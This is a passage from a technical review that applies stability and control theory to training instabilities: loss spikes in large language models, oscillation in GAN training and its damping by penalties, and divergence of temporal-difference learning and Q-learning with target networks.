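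Large logits are also not dangerous in themselves, so their growth is a better warning than their size. *MUON-RT* (2026) measured logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used open model, compared with the threshold of 100 in Kimi K2. These logits barely changed during fine-tuning.

**Activation outliers.** DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Its loss spikes consistently coincided with extreme activations in the expert layers, and routing seemed to make them more extreme. It is the largest model with a published diagnosis of its spikes, but the evidence is correlational and, according to the report, the theory behind the remedies remains open.

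**Numerical precision.** Chen and colleagues studied "time-bomb spikes", their name for late divergences in models that had looked healthy for most of training. The output layer gives every word in the vocabulary a score, or logit. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, but Adam lets the average logit drift because it divides each word's gradient by a different √q.

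The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but most large models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose only values between 512 and 1,024 are multiples of 4. Scores of 0 and 1 make the second word 2.7 times as likely as the first. If both scores rise by 600, they round to the same number, and the two words become equally likely.

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation directly by varying the precision of the output layer in models with 28 million parameters. Models with the lowest-precision output layers failed first, followed by those with standard mixed-precision ones. Models with 32-bit output layers stayed stable in all five runs. The learning rates were much higher than usual, and the researchers warn that spikes in large models may differ. However, *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a large mixture-of-experts model, traces most of that model's spikes to low precision and activation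 outliers. It also reports more spikes when the position-encoding calculation used bfloat16.

*Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu et al., 2025) compares each input to a layer with the direction that the layer amplifies most. In a healthy layer, some inputs have a positive component along this direction and others a negative one. If nearly all the components have the same sign, updates can keep reinforcing that direction until the weights and activations explode.

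Qiu and colleagues tested this on two failures. In a GPT-2 model with low-precision attention, the signs had become visibly lopsided by step 6,671, and the loss exploded around step 11,000. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained with a deliberately high learning rate, the warning came by step 76 and the explosion around step 647. These lead times are long, but they looked only at layers they had already identified as the source of trouble. An engineer watching every layer would have many more chances of a false alarm, and two failures and two stable comparison runs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

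Curvature could still matter, because growing logits or outliers could raise the preconditioned sharpness until the run crosses the stability threshold. Rounding, by contrast, introduces an error into the computed gradient that a Hessian from exact arithmetic would not show. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists it as an open problem whether spikes in large runs come from crossing a stability boundary or from something else.

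### What the remedies act on

Warm-up starts with a small learning rate, which keeps the stability threshold high while the network is still in a sharp region. *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021) supports this explanation for Adam in an image network. The preconditioned sharpness adapted to the warm-up schedule, and training became unstable just as this sharpness crossed the threshold.

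Warm-up cannot do much about later spikes. In the six K2-Horizon training phases with a constant peak learning rate, between a third and just over half of the spikes came after the first 40% of training. In the smallest model, whose learning rate fell steadily, only 9% did. *K2-V2* (2025) also reports that the vast majority of spikes came early in an earlier model with a falling learning rate. Stability analysis would predict this because a falling rate raises the threshold, although the models also differed in other ways.

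Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, which stops one extreme batch from moving the parameters too far. It does not prevent the slow decline of q, because gradients are too small to be clipped while q declines. In Bai and colleagues' two-layer network, the gradient norm was about 0.01 before the spike, well below the usual clipping limit of 1. Clipping could also prolong a spike, because clipped gradients add less to q. K2-Horizon's training run clipped gradients on about 1.5% of steps in its first phase, yet most of its spikes occurred in that phase.

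**A lower β₂** makes the average q respond faster. **A larger ε** limits the effective step size, since Adam divides by √q + ε. In the two-layer network, raising ε to 0.1 at the start of the spike removed it. However, such a large ε also makes Adam behave more like plain momentum, which may be a poor trade for a whole run.

**Query-key normalization** fixes the scale of queries and keys before the model multiplies them, so attention logits cannot grow without limit. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) found that normalizing each attention head separately stopped logit growth under Muon, but normalizing all the heads in a layer together did not, because a few heads could still grow at the expense of the rest. Chen and colleagues used query-key normalization in every run and still saw spikes from the output layer, so it removes one cause of spikes but not all of them.

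**Logit clipping**, as published by Kimi, finds the largest attention logit after each step and scales down the query and key weights if that logit is above a limit. For example, if the largest logit is 400 and the limit is 100, halving both sets of weights brings it back to 100. In control terms, this is a feedback controller with a dead zone, because it does nothing when the largest logit is within the limit. Clipping can also overcorrect: in models where several query heads share one key, *Motif 3* (2026) found in early tests that repeated clipping shrank the shared key weights towards zero faster than training could restore them.

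DeepSeek-V4's training used two other measures, limiting the values inside the expert layers to a fixed range and, after a spike, temporarily choosing the experts with an older copy of the parameters. Using the older copy adds a delay to the loop between the router and the rest of the network. Delays usually make feedback loops less stable, as the passivity bounds for momentum show, so it is hard to explain with the tools described so far why this one helped. It could break a fast loop in which outliers change the routing and the new routing produces more outliers.

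### Whether anyone has forecast a spike

No stability measure has a published record, or a published false-alarm rate, for forecasting spikes in large runs. Bai and colleagues stopped at models with 187 million parameters, about 1/2,000 the size of K2-Horizon, because the curvature calculations required too much compute. The automatic systems in K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4 respond to spikes after they happen.

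The closest thing to a large-scale test is K2-Horizon's analysis of its gradient norm. When the norm rose by one standard deviation over the last ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably help predict spikes, so the late rise may already be part of the spike.

A rough calculation shows that this signal is weak. In the first phase, about one step in 800 started a spike. A gradient norm two standard deviations above normal would raise that to about one in 200, so an alarm at this level would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Restarting from a recent checkpoint loses at most 250 steps, and slowing down for 200 false alarms per spike could easily set training back further.

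The recurring spike near step 199,538 would be a much better test of stability theory. Researchers could resume training from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and measure preconditioned sharpness at every step, both in the branch that spiked and in the one that did not. If sharpness crossed the stability threshold only in the branch that spiked, and did so before the loss rose, that would be the first good evidence that the theory can predict a spike in a model of this size.

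## Generative adversarial networks: oscillation and damping

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. GANs train two networks with opposing objectives, so a rising loss is not as clear a sign of trouble as it is in language-model training, which lowers a single loss. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images, and the discriminator scores each sample. The discriminator's updates raise the scores of real samples and lower those of generated ones, while the generator's updates raise the scores of generated samples. Each network's gradient depends on the other's current parameters, so the two form a feedback loop.

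Training should end at an equilibrium, where neither network can improve its objective by changing its own parameters alone. If the networks are flexible enough, the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly at this equilibrium, and the discriminator scores every sample zero. The equilibrium is a fixed point of the updates, but it isn't a minimum of any loss that both networks share.

### Oscillation in two parameters

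*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduced this loop to a two-parameter model it called the Dirac GAN. *Understanding and Stabilizing GANs' Training Dynamics using Control Theory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) studied a version in which every real sample is the same number c, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives a sample x the score φx.

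With the Wasserstein loss, which uses the raw scores, the discriminator maximizes φc − φθ and the generator maximizes φθ. (The full Wasserstein method also limits the slope φ, but this has no effect near the equilibrium.) In continuous time, the parameters follow

dφ/dt = c − θ, dθ/dt = φ

If θ starts below c, the slope φ grows and pushes θ upwards. When θ reaches c, φ is at its largest, so θ overshoots. The slope then falls, turns negative, and pulls θ back below c.

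To find the poles, take signals of the form e^(st), which differentiation multiplies by s. The equations become sΦ = C − Θ and sΘ = Φ, where capitals denote amplitudes, so

Θ = C/(s² + 1)

The poles are ±i, on the boundary between decay and growth. The quantity φ² + (θ − c)² stays constant, so the parameters circle the equilibrium forever, like a mass on a spring without friction.

Gradient descent makes this worse. If both networks update simultaneously, the eigenvalues are 1 ± iη, and each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, one cycle takes 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%. Halving η reduces the growth to 17% per cycle, but no learning rate is small enough to stop it, whereas gradient descent on a parabola is stable at any learning rate below a threshold.

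### The timing of the updates

How fast the oscillation grows or shrinks depends on when each network computes its gradient. In alternating updates, the generator moves first and the discriminator responds to its new output. The extragradient method takes a trial step with both networks, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original position. The optimistic method replaces the current gradient gₖ with 2gₖ − gₖ₋₁, which extrapolates from the last two gradients. On the Wasserstein Dirac GAN, the methods behave as follows:

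| Update | Average change in distance per step at η = 0.1 | Learning rates that converge |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | × 1.0050 | None |
| Alternating | × 1 | None |
| Extragradient | × 0.9950 | η < 1 |
| Optimistic | × 0.9949 | η < 0.577 |

Delay explains these differences. Each update lags by half a step, as in the passivity analysis of gradient descent, so a loop of two simultaneous updates lags by one step. For small η, each step of delay makes the oscillation grow by about η²/2 per step. Alternating updates remove the delay. Extragradient and optimistic updates use gradients from about one step ahead in both networks. This cancels the delay and leaves one step of lead, so the oscillation shrinks.

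Momentum adds more delay. At η = 0.01, normalized momentum with β = 0.9 in both networks makes the oscillation grow about 18 times as fast. Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in continuous time, where adding momentum to the discriminator changes the denominator to s³ + τs² + 1. Here τ is the rate at which old gradients fade, and for every positive τ, some poles have a positive real part.

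Extragradient, which Galina Korpelevich proposed in 1976, is guaranteed to converge globally in convex–concave games whose gradients change at a bounded rate. The shared objective in such a game is convex in the minimizing network's parameters and concave in the maximizing network's, a condition that neural networks do not meet. Convergence can also be slow because the improvement per step depends on the square of the coupling between the networks. In a direction where the coupling is ten times weaker, the error shrinks about a hundred times more slowly.

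### Damping the discriminator

An engineer would add friction to this loop. Xu and colleagues do so by feeding the discriminator's slope back into its own update with strength λ:

dφ/dt = c − θ − λφ

The denominator becomes s² + λs + 1, and both poles have negative real parts for any positive λ. The quantity [φ² + (θ − c)²]/2 now falls at the rate λφ², so it is a Lyapunov function. The feedback does not move the equilibrium, because φ is zero there and so is the feedback.

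| λ | Poles | Slowest decay rate | Largest stable η, simultaneous updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±i | 0 | None |
| 0.5 | −0.25 ± 0.97i | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1, twice | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | −0.10 and −9.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The table shows that too much damping is also a problem. At λ = 10 the oscillation is gone, but θ approaches c more slowly than at λ = 0.5, and the learning-rate limit is lower.

Subtracting λφ from the update is equivalent to subtracting λφ²/2 from the discriminator's objective. To extend this to a real network, Xu and colleagues treat the score D(x) of every possible sample x as a separate variable. Feedback of −λD(x) then corresponds to a penalty of λ/2 times D(x)², summed over all x. Most possible images are meaningless, so Xu and colleagues instead average the squared score over stored real and generated images from earlier batches. The derivation is approximate because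 a network's scores depend on shared parameters and cannot change independently.

Mescheder and colleagues had already proposed penalizing the discriminator's slope instead of its score. Their R1 penalty is

(γ/2) E|∇ₓD(x)|²

where the average E is over real samples. R2 is the same penalty on generated samples. In the Dirac GAN the slope is φ everywhere, so both reduce to γφ²/2, the same damping term with γ in place of λ. In a network, a slope penalty and a score penalty can have quite different effects.

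Xu and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses an image classifier's features to compare generated images with real ones; lower is better. The "standard loss" is the original GAN loss, which applies a logistic function to the scores.

| Penalty on the discriminator | FID, Wasserstein loss | FID, standard loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105.2 | 28.5 |
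| Slope, pulled towards 0 | 30.4 | 28.4 |
| Slope, pulled towards 1 | 28.2 | not reported |
| Score, λ = 2 | 23.5 | 21.6 |
| Score, λ = 5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Score, λ = 10 | 21.1 | 22.2 |

The score penalty gave the best images with both losses, and its results varied little with λ. It also trained faster, running at about eight iterations per second on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, compared with four for the slope penalty.

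Each of these figures is the best value reached during training, so they are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. With the standard loss, the best score without a penalty was almost the same as with the slope penalty, but the learning curves differed greatly. Without a penalty, the runs on CIFAR-10 eventually diverged with every loss tested, and the runs on CelebA diverged from the start. Both kinds of penalty stabilized training.

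The largest improvement came in a network with spectral normalization, which limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change with its input. With the Wasserstein loss, adding the score penalty raised the network's inception score, a measure of image quality, from 3.29 to 8.14. With the hinge loss, which already worked well in this network, the score rose only from 8.28 to 8.54.

### Why two analyses of the standard GAN disagree

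Xu and colleagues list the Dirac GAN with the standard loss as stable even without a penalty, but Mescheder and colleagues find that the same model with the same loss circles forever. Both calculations are correct, and their results differ because they place the data at different points.

With the data at c, linearizing the standard loss around the equilibrium gives

dφ/dt ≈ −(c²/2)φ − (θ − c)/2, dθ/dt ≈ φ/2

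and the denominator is s² + (c²/2)s + ¼. The middle term is damping, which the loss itself supplies. Xu and colleagues set c = 1, so their poles are −0.25 ± 0.43i and the oscillation dies out. Mescheder and colleagues set c = 0, which removes the damping and leaves poles at ±0.5i. At c = 0.1 the model is technically stable, but the oscillation takes a hundred times as long to decay as at c = 1.

The position of the real data matters because this discriminator always scores the number zero as zero. The standard loss resists extreme scores on real data. If the data sit at 1, a steep slope produces an extreme score, so the loss pushes the slope back. If they sit at zero, the slope does not affect the scores of real samples, so nothing pushes it back. The Wasserstein loss is linear in the scores, so it provides no damping at any position.

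Two variations confirm this explanation. In the first, Mescheder and colleagues keep the data at zero but use the discriminator φeˣ, which equals φ at x = 0. The denominator is then the same one that Xu and colleagues obtain for data at 1. In the second, Mescheder and colleagues add random noise to both real and generated samples. Noise with variance σ² has the same effect on the denominator as moving the data to c = σ, because the damping depends on the average of x².

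The version with data at zero is probably the better model of training on images. Natural images occupy a thin region of the space of pixel values, and the discriminator's slope perpendicular to this region barely affects its scores on real images. Mescheder and colleagues argue that such slopes keep pushing the generator away from the data even after it has matched them.

The score penalty has the same weakness. If the data are at zero, real samples have a score of zero whatever the slope, so penalizing their scores adds no damping. Stored generated samples away from zero add some damping, but it fades as the oscillation shrinks. A slope penalty damps the oscillation equally well wherever the data are.

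The Dirac GAN with data at 1 poorly predicted which losses would train real networks. Of the four losses Xu and colleagues classified, it correctly predicted instability for the Wasserstein and hinge losses but wrongly predicted stability for the standard and least-squares losses. It predicted relative stability better, since the standard and least-squares losses were more stable than the Wasserstein loss on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that the nonlinearity of neural networks causes the divergence. Undamped slopes perpendicular to the data could also explain it, and the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

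The version of the Dirac GAN with data at zero can fail to converge under training methods that work well on larger networks. WGAN-GP, a popular variant, pulls the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0, so the slope cannot settle at its equilibrium value of zero. Mescheder and colleagues prove that WGAN-GP does not converge on the Dirac GAN, yet it performed well in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They suggest that WGAN-GP may circle very close to the equilibrium, or that larger networks may have other stable equilibria that the toy discriminator cannot represent.

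### What the general proofs assume

To prove that a full GAN is stable near an equilibrium, researchers linearize both networks' updates there and check that the poles have negative real parts. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter gave such a proof in 2017 for GANs without penalties. They assumed that the generator can match the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any small deviation, and that the loss has the curvature needed for damping. The proof also requires real and generated samples to spread over the sample space with a smooth density, or at least to occupy the same region near the equilibrium.

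The Dirac GAN violates the last condition, because the generated point and the data point coincide only at the equilibrium. Images probably violate it too, or come close. If the data form a thin layer of nonzero thickness, the poles lie just to the left of the imaginary axis, and training may need an impractically small learning rate.

Mescheder and colleagues prove local convergence without the condition on densities, as long as training includes R1 or R2. They keep most of the other assumptions, including a generator that can match the data exactly, and require a small enough learning rate. R1 also let them train a GAN on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Without a penalty, the generator soon produced only a few kinds of image, a failure called mode collapse.

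Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017 to train the discriminator and the generator at different learning rates. Their convergence proof assumes that the best discriminator changes continuously as the generator changes. This assumption fails for the Dirac GAN with the standard loss and data at zero, where no best discriminator exists away from the equilibrium because a steeper slope is always better. Mescheder and colleagues tried two learning rates on this GAN and saw no sign of convergence.

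Separate learning rates for the discriminator and generator can strengthen existing damping but cannot create it. With discriminator rate a and generator rate b, the denominator for the Wasserstein loss is s² + aλs + ab. Without damping (λ = 0), the poles are imaginary for any a and b. With λ = 0.5, changing the rates from a = b = 1 to a = 4 and b = ¼ moves the poles from −0.25 ± 0.97i to a double pole at −1. Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning also use two time scales, but their loops have a different structure.

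**Quadratic constraints.** The method that certified momentum on convex losses also extends to games. Gramlich, Ebenbauer and Scherer (2020), in *Convex Synthesis of Accelerated Gradient Algorithms for Optimization and Saddle Point Problems*, assume that the Hessian of the shared objective always lies between two known matrices, M and L. These must have the same number of positive eigenvalues, the same number of negative ones, and no zero eigenvalues. Every objective in the class then has exactly one critical point, which can be a saddle, and the update

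zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − 2(M + L)⁻¹∇f(zₖ)

converges to it, where z contains the parameters of both networks. Semidefinite programs can then search for faster algorithms with memory.

For the Wasserstein Dirac GAN, the Hessian is constant and has eigenvalues 1 and −1. If we know it exactly, this update reaches the equilibrium in one step, because it moves θ according to the discriminator's gradient and φ according to the generator's. If every eigenvalue of the error in our estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5, the distance to the equilibrium at least halves at each step. If those eigenvalues can reach 1, the class of objectives includes some without a critical point, and no guarantee is possible. In a real GAN, nobody knows how millions of parameters in one network are coupled to those in the other, so we cannot yet use this theory to certify a training run.

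### How far the theory shaped R3GAN

R3GAN is the clearest attempt to build a competitive image generator from this analysis. Earlier systems such as StyleGAN2 already used R1, along with many tricks found by trial and error. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) replaced the loss, then removed the tricks and rebuilt both networks to create R3GAN.

The relativistic pairing loss compares each generated sample with a real one and depends only on the difference between the discriminator's two scores. This reduces mode collapse. If the loss treats real and generated samples separately, the generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past a single boundary, whereas pairing makes each real sample a separate reference point.

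Pairing does not stop the oscillation. In the Dirac GAN, the difference in scores is φ(θ − c), so the loop behaves as if the data were at zero, whatever the value of c. The relativistic loss therefore lacks the damping that the standard loss has at c = 1. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the relativistic loss can fail to converge without a penalty, and that adding R1 or R2 restores local convergence.

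According to this theorem, either penalty should be enough near the equilibrium. They tested this on StackedMNIST, a dataset of digit images with 1,000 distinct types:

| Loss | R1 only | R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Diverged | 693 types |
| Relativistic pairing | Diverged | 1,000 types |

With R1 alone, training diverged early, and with the relativistic loss, varying γ from 0.1 to 100 did not help. The discriminator's slope exploded on generated samples, where R1 does not penalize it. Early in training these samples are far from the real ones, so the local theorem does not apply. The theory was right about the type of penalty, but only an experiment showed that this network needed it on both real and generated samples.

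The ablations on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, give a rough idea of how much the new loss contributed:

| Configuration | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its tricks, R1 only | 12.46 |
| With the new loss | 11.65 |
| With the new loss and new architecture | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for only 0.81 of the 5.41-point improvement over the stripped-down model. Huang and colleagues argue that its stability allowed them to modernize the architecture. The StackedMNIST result makes this plausible, but the ablation has no run of the new architecture with the old loss, so it does not test the claim directly. The stripped-down model also trained stably on faces with R1 alone. After longer training with tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

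R3GAN's optimizer settings also fit the stability analysis. It uses Adam without momentum (β₁ = 0), because momentum often makes GAN training fail. It also keeps β₂ at or below 0.99, since 0.999 caused instability on ImageNet. This instability may come from the same slow correction that can cause loss spikes in Adam, although Huang and colleagues did not trace its cause.

They also tried applying the penalties only once every eight batches, a common way to save computation. This made the FID slightly worse on real images but caused complete failure on StackedMNIST and several two-dimensional datasets. In the Dirac GAN, if one update carries eight steps' worth of damping, the feedback alone pushes φ past zero once 8ηλ exceeds 1, which may explain the failures. Engineers who test this shortcut only on photographs could easily miss the problem.

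Others have since adopted R3GAN for its reported stability. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), for example, uses it to generate images of embryos. Such uses do not show whether damping is the reason R3GAN trains well. Huang and colleagues did not test the method on ImageNet above 64 × 64 pixels or on large text-to-image models, so their results leave open whether the two penalties are enough in those settings.

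## Temporal-difference learning and actor-critic loops

A GAN's two networks supply each other's training signal. In reinforcement learning, a single network can form a similar feedback loop because its outputs help set its training targets.

A reinforcement-learning agent takes actions, moves from state to state and receives rewards. The value of a state is the expected total of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. Here the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates its value estimate V after every move. If the agent goes from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, TD learning moves V(s) toward the target r + γV(s′). Using the estimate for the next state to update the current one is called bootstrapping.

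The critic is the network that estimates values. Actor-critic methods add an actor, a second network that chooses actions and learns from the critic's estimates. Many methods also keep a target network, an older copy of the critic that supplies V(s′).

The simplest critic is linear, V(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a vector of features of the state and w contains the weights. Its update is

w ← w + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]φ(s)

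The TD update would be a gradient step on the squared error if the target were fixed. But the target also depends on w, so TD learning is not in general gradient descent on any loss, and we cannot use the sharpness of a loss to determine whether it is stable.

### Two states and one weight

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a very small example of divergence in 1997, which van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use to explain the problem. State 1 leads to state 2, and their features are 1 and 2, so a single weight gives them the values w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. Updating only state 1 gives

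w ← w + η(2γw − w) = [1 + η(2γ − 1)]w

If γ is above ½, the multiplier exceeds 1 at every positive learning rate. At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1 it is 1.098, and w grows more than 10,000-fold in 100 steps. The loop has positive feedback because raising the value of state 1 towards its target raises the target by almost twice as much. In continuous time the pole is at 2γ − 1, well inside the unstable half of the plane, whereas the undamped GAN's poles were on the boundary.

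Updates to state 2 can counteract this growth. Suppose that state 2 leads back to itself with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the episode. At γ = 0.99, an update of state 1 changes w by +0.98ηw, and an update of state 2 changes it by −0.436ηw on average. The weight shrinks only if state 2 receives more than about 2.25 updates for each update of state 1. An agent that learns from its own experience visits state 2 ten times per episode on average, so its estimates converge. If we sample the two states equally often, the estimates diverge.

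### The condition that off-policy data break

Data are on-policy if they come from the policy whose values the critic is estimating, and off-policy if they come from a different policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that linear TD learning converges with on-policy data when the learning rate decreases suitably. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, contrasts this guarantee with the inconsistencies that off-policy data can introduce.

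To see where the difference arises, take any direction u in weight space, and let a = u·φ(s) and b = u·φ(s′). The average update reduces an error along u if

γE[ab] < E[a²]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds E[ab] by √(E[a²]E[b²]), so the condition holds whenever E[b²] ≤ E[a²]. In a long on-policy run, each state appears as a next state as often as it appears as a current one, so the two averages are equal, and the discount makes the inequality strict. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) shows that this step fails under off-policy sampling, because E[b²] can then be arbitrarily large. Sampling only state 1 in the example makes a² = 1 and b² = 4, so γE[ab] is 1.98, but the condition requires it to be less than 1.

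Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". The best-known example is Leemon Baird's six-state problem from 1995, in which the weights of linear Q-learning grow without bound. Gallici and colleagues show that a nonlinear critic adds a term containing the prediction error times the network's second derivatives, and that this term can violate the stability condition even when the data are on-policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes any two members of the triad as safe together, which is therefore too optimistic for neural networks.

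Baird proposed gradient descent on the squared difference between V(s) and its target, accounting for the target's dependence on the weights. The updates then follow the gradient of a true loss, which guarantees convergence, but to a different fixed point from that of temporal-difference learning.

### Q-learning as a switching system

Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Its target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over next actions a′. It is off-policy because the agent explores while the target uses the action with the highest estimated value. The maximum makes the update nonlinear, but with a linear critic the update is linear for any fixed choice of greedy actions.

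Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use this to write the average error x, the distance of the weights from a fixed point, as

xₖ₊₁ = Aₖxₖ, with A = I − ηG + ηγM

Here G is the average of φφᵀ over the data, and M is the average of φφ′ᵀ, where φ′ contains the features of the next state and the action chosen there. Each policy has its own M and therefore its own A. At every step, the current weights determine which A, or which weighted mixture of these matrices, applies.

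Checking each matrix separately is not enough. For example, take the matrices

[0, 2; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 2, 0]

Applying either matrix twice sends every vector to zero, but alternating the two multiplies some vectors by 4 every two steps. The joint spectral radius, the fastest growth per step over all possible sequences, is the right measure, and here it is 2.

Lee and Lim prove that if the joint spectral radius is below 1, linear Q-learning has a unique fixed point and the averaged updates converge to it from any starting point. Their Lyapunov function adds up the largest squared errors that any sequence could produce after zero steps, one step, two steps and so on, weighted to keep the sum finite.

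The test can also fail on a run that converges, because it covers every sequence of multipliers, including ones that no real run can produce. One of Lee and Lim's examples has one state and two actions, whose features are 1 and −2. The error is multiplied by 0.397 when w is positive and by −1.304 when w is negative, so the joint spectral radius is 1.304. But the second multiplier makes w positive, and only the first applies after that, so every run converges.

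### When a target network helps

Deep Q-networks (DQN), which learned to play Atari games in 2013, later gained a target network that is a periodic copy of the critic. While the copy stays fixed, training is an ordinary least-squares problem, stable for η below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of G, the familiar gradient-descent limit. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, shows that m steps between copies multiply the error by

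B + (I − ηG)ᵐ(I − B), where B = γG⁻¹M

At m = 1 this is plain Q-learning. As m grows, the second term vanishes and leaves B. B describes projected value iteration, which fits each set of targets completely before computing the next.

In the earlier two-state example, with one weight, both states sampled equally often, and γ = 0.99, B is 1.109 and the multiplier stays above 1 for every period m. The target network only slows the divergence, as van Hasselt and colleagues also note for the original example.

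With a second weight, the features become (1, 0) and (2, 1). Plain TD learning still diverges at every learning rate, but the spectral radius of B falls to 0.891. At η = 0.1, periods of up to 11 steps diverge and periods of 12 or more converge. The second weight helps because it lets the two states have independent values, so the critic can fit any target exactly and the discount shrinks the error at each copy.

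*Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) gives the same explanation for Baird's problem, where a target network stops the divergence. It also presents a problem with an incomplete set of features where a target network is not enough. For this it adds truncation, which limits the size of the estimates.

Long periods can also do harm. Lee and Lim have a two-state example that plain Q-learning solves in one step, while projected value iteration multiplies the error by about −4 each time. For Q-learning in general, Lee distinguishes four cases according to whether the joint spectral radius is below 1 at each extreme:

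| Plain Q-learning | Projected value iteration | Periods guaranteed to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 1 | 1, and all sufficiently long ones |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | All sufficiently long ones |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | 1 |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | None, though an intermediate period may work |

Lee states the results for plain Q-learning for short periods but proves them only for a period of 1. The theorem also doesn't specify what period is long enough, and a value above 1 does not prove that a run diverges.

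**Soft updates** move the target a fraction of the way towards the critic at every step. They converge for all sufficiently small positive fractions if projected value iteration passes the test. They converge for fractions close to 1 if plain Q-learning passes the test and the target moves after the critic. If the target moves first, it uses critic weights that are one step old, and this delay requires a separate test.

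**Averaged updates** combine the results of all periods, with geometrically decreasing weights on longer periods. *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) shows that varying one parameter moves the method continuously from plain Q-learning to projected value iteration. Averaging cannot stabilize the one-weight example, because the multiplier for every period is above 1.

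Using a periodically copied target for stability can also slow learning. Plain Q-learning is already stable if the critic stores a separate value for every state and action. In Lee's simplest version, which updates every entry at once, the error is multiplied by 0.999 per step in the worst case at γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1. If the target is copied every 100 steps, the worst-case multiplier is about 0.99 per copy, or 0.9999 per step, so the error shrinks ten times more slowly.

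Random samples change this comparison because a longer period averages out more noise. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) bounds the expected error after each copy by γ times the previous error plus the error made in fitting the targets. Rough fits are good enough early on, when the first term dominates, but fitting errors dominate near the solution, so the period should grow in proportion to γ^(−2n/3), where n is the number of copies. At γ = 0.99, the period doubles about every 103 copies. This schedule needs fewer samples than the best constant period, by a logarithmic factor.

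The proof covers only value functions stored as tables, but growing periods also made training visibly steadier in a Lunar Lander simulation with a neural critic. Weissmann and colleagues used plain SGD instead of Adam in the simulation to stay close to the theory.

Another alternative is to train the target network by gradient descent to match the critic. Lee, Park and Lee (2025), in *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking*, prove that this converges when the values are stored in a table. On small control tasks, the method performed about as well as DQN on average. It learned faster at first but then often collapsed, which they attribute to overshooting in the target network's updates.

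### How often deep networks diverge

DQN combines all three members of the deadly triad and still works. Van Hasselt and colleagues investigated why by training 336 variants three times on each of 57 Atari games. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They called estimates beyond that limit "soft divergence".

No run diverged without bound. Plain Q-learning passed the limit in 61% of runs, and variants that took their target values from a separate network passed it least often. Estimates frequently rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Game performance also tended to be worse in the runs that passed the limit.

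The theory was mostly right about what makes plain Q-learning less stable:

| Change | Share of runs that passed the limit |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 1 step instead of 10 | 94% instead of 21% |
| Prioritizing surprising experiences strongly instead of not at all | 77% instead of 52% |
| Larger instead of small networks | 67% instead of 53% |

Bootstrapping after ten steps instead of one weakens the feedback, because it multiplies the next estimate by γ¹⁰, about 0.90, instead of 0.99. Prioritized sampling makes the data more off-policy. The result for network size contradicted the paper's hypothesis that a more flexible network would behave more like a table.

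The recovery from huge values resembles the edge of stability, where linear analysis correctly predicts that oscillations will grow but not that they will stop. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this recovery in the two-state example by making the value w(φ + u), where u is a second learned parameter. The values grow at first, as before, but learning also changes u, and therefore the ratio of the two features, and the values eventually return to zero.

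Deep Q-learning can achieve good results without a target network. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) linearized the update of a neural critic to study when it brings the estimates closer to the solution. They used this analysis to build an algorithm that trained stably without a target network and performed near or above the state of the art on standard simulated-robot tasks.

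Gallici and colleagues instead used layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a fixed overall size. If the features have length at most 1, then

γab − a² ≤ γ²b²/4 ≤ γ²|u|²/4

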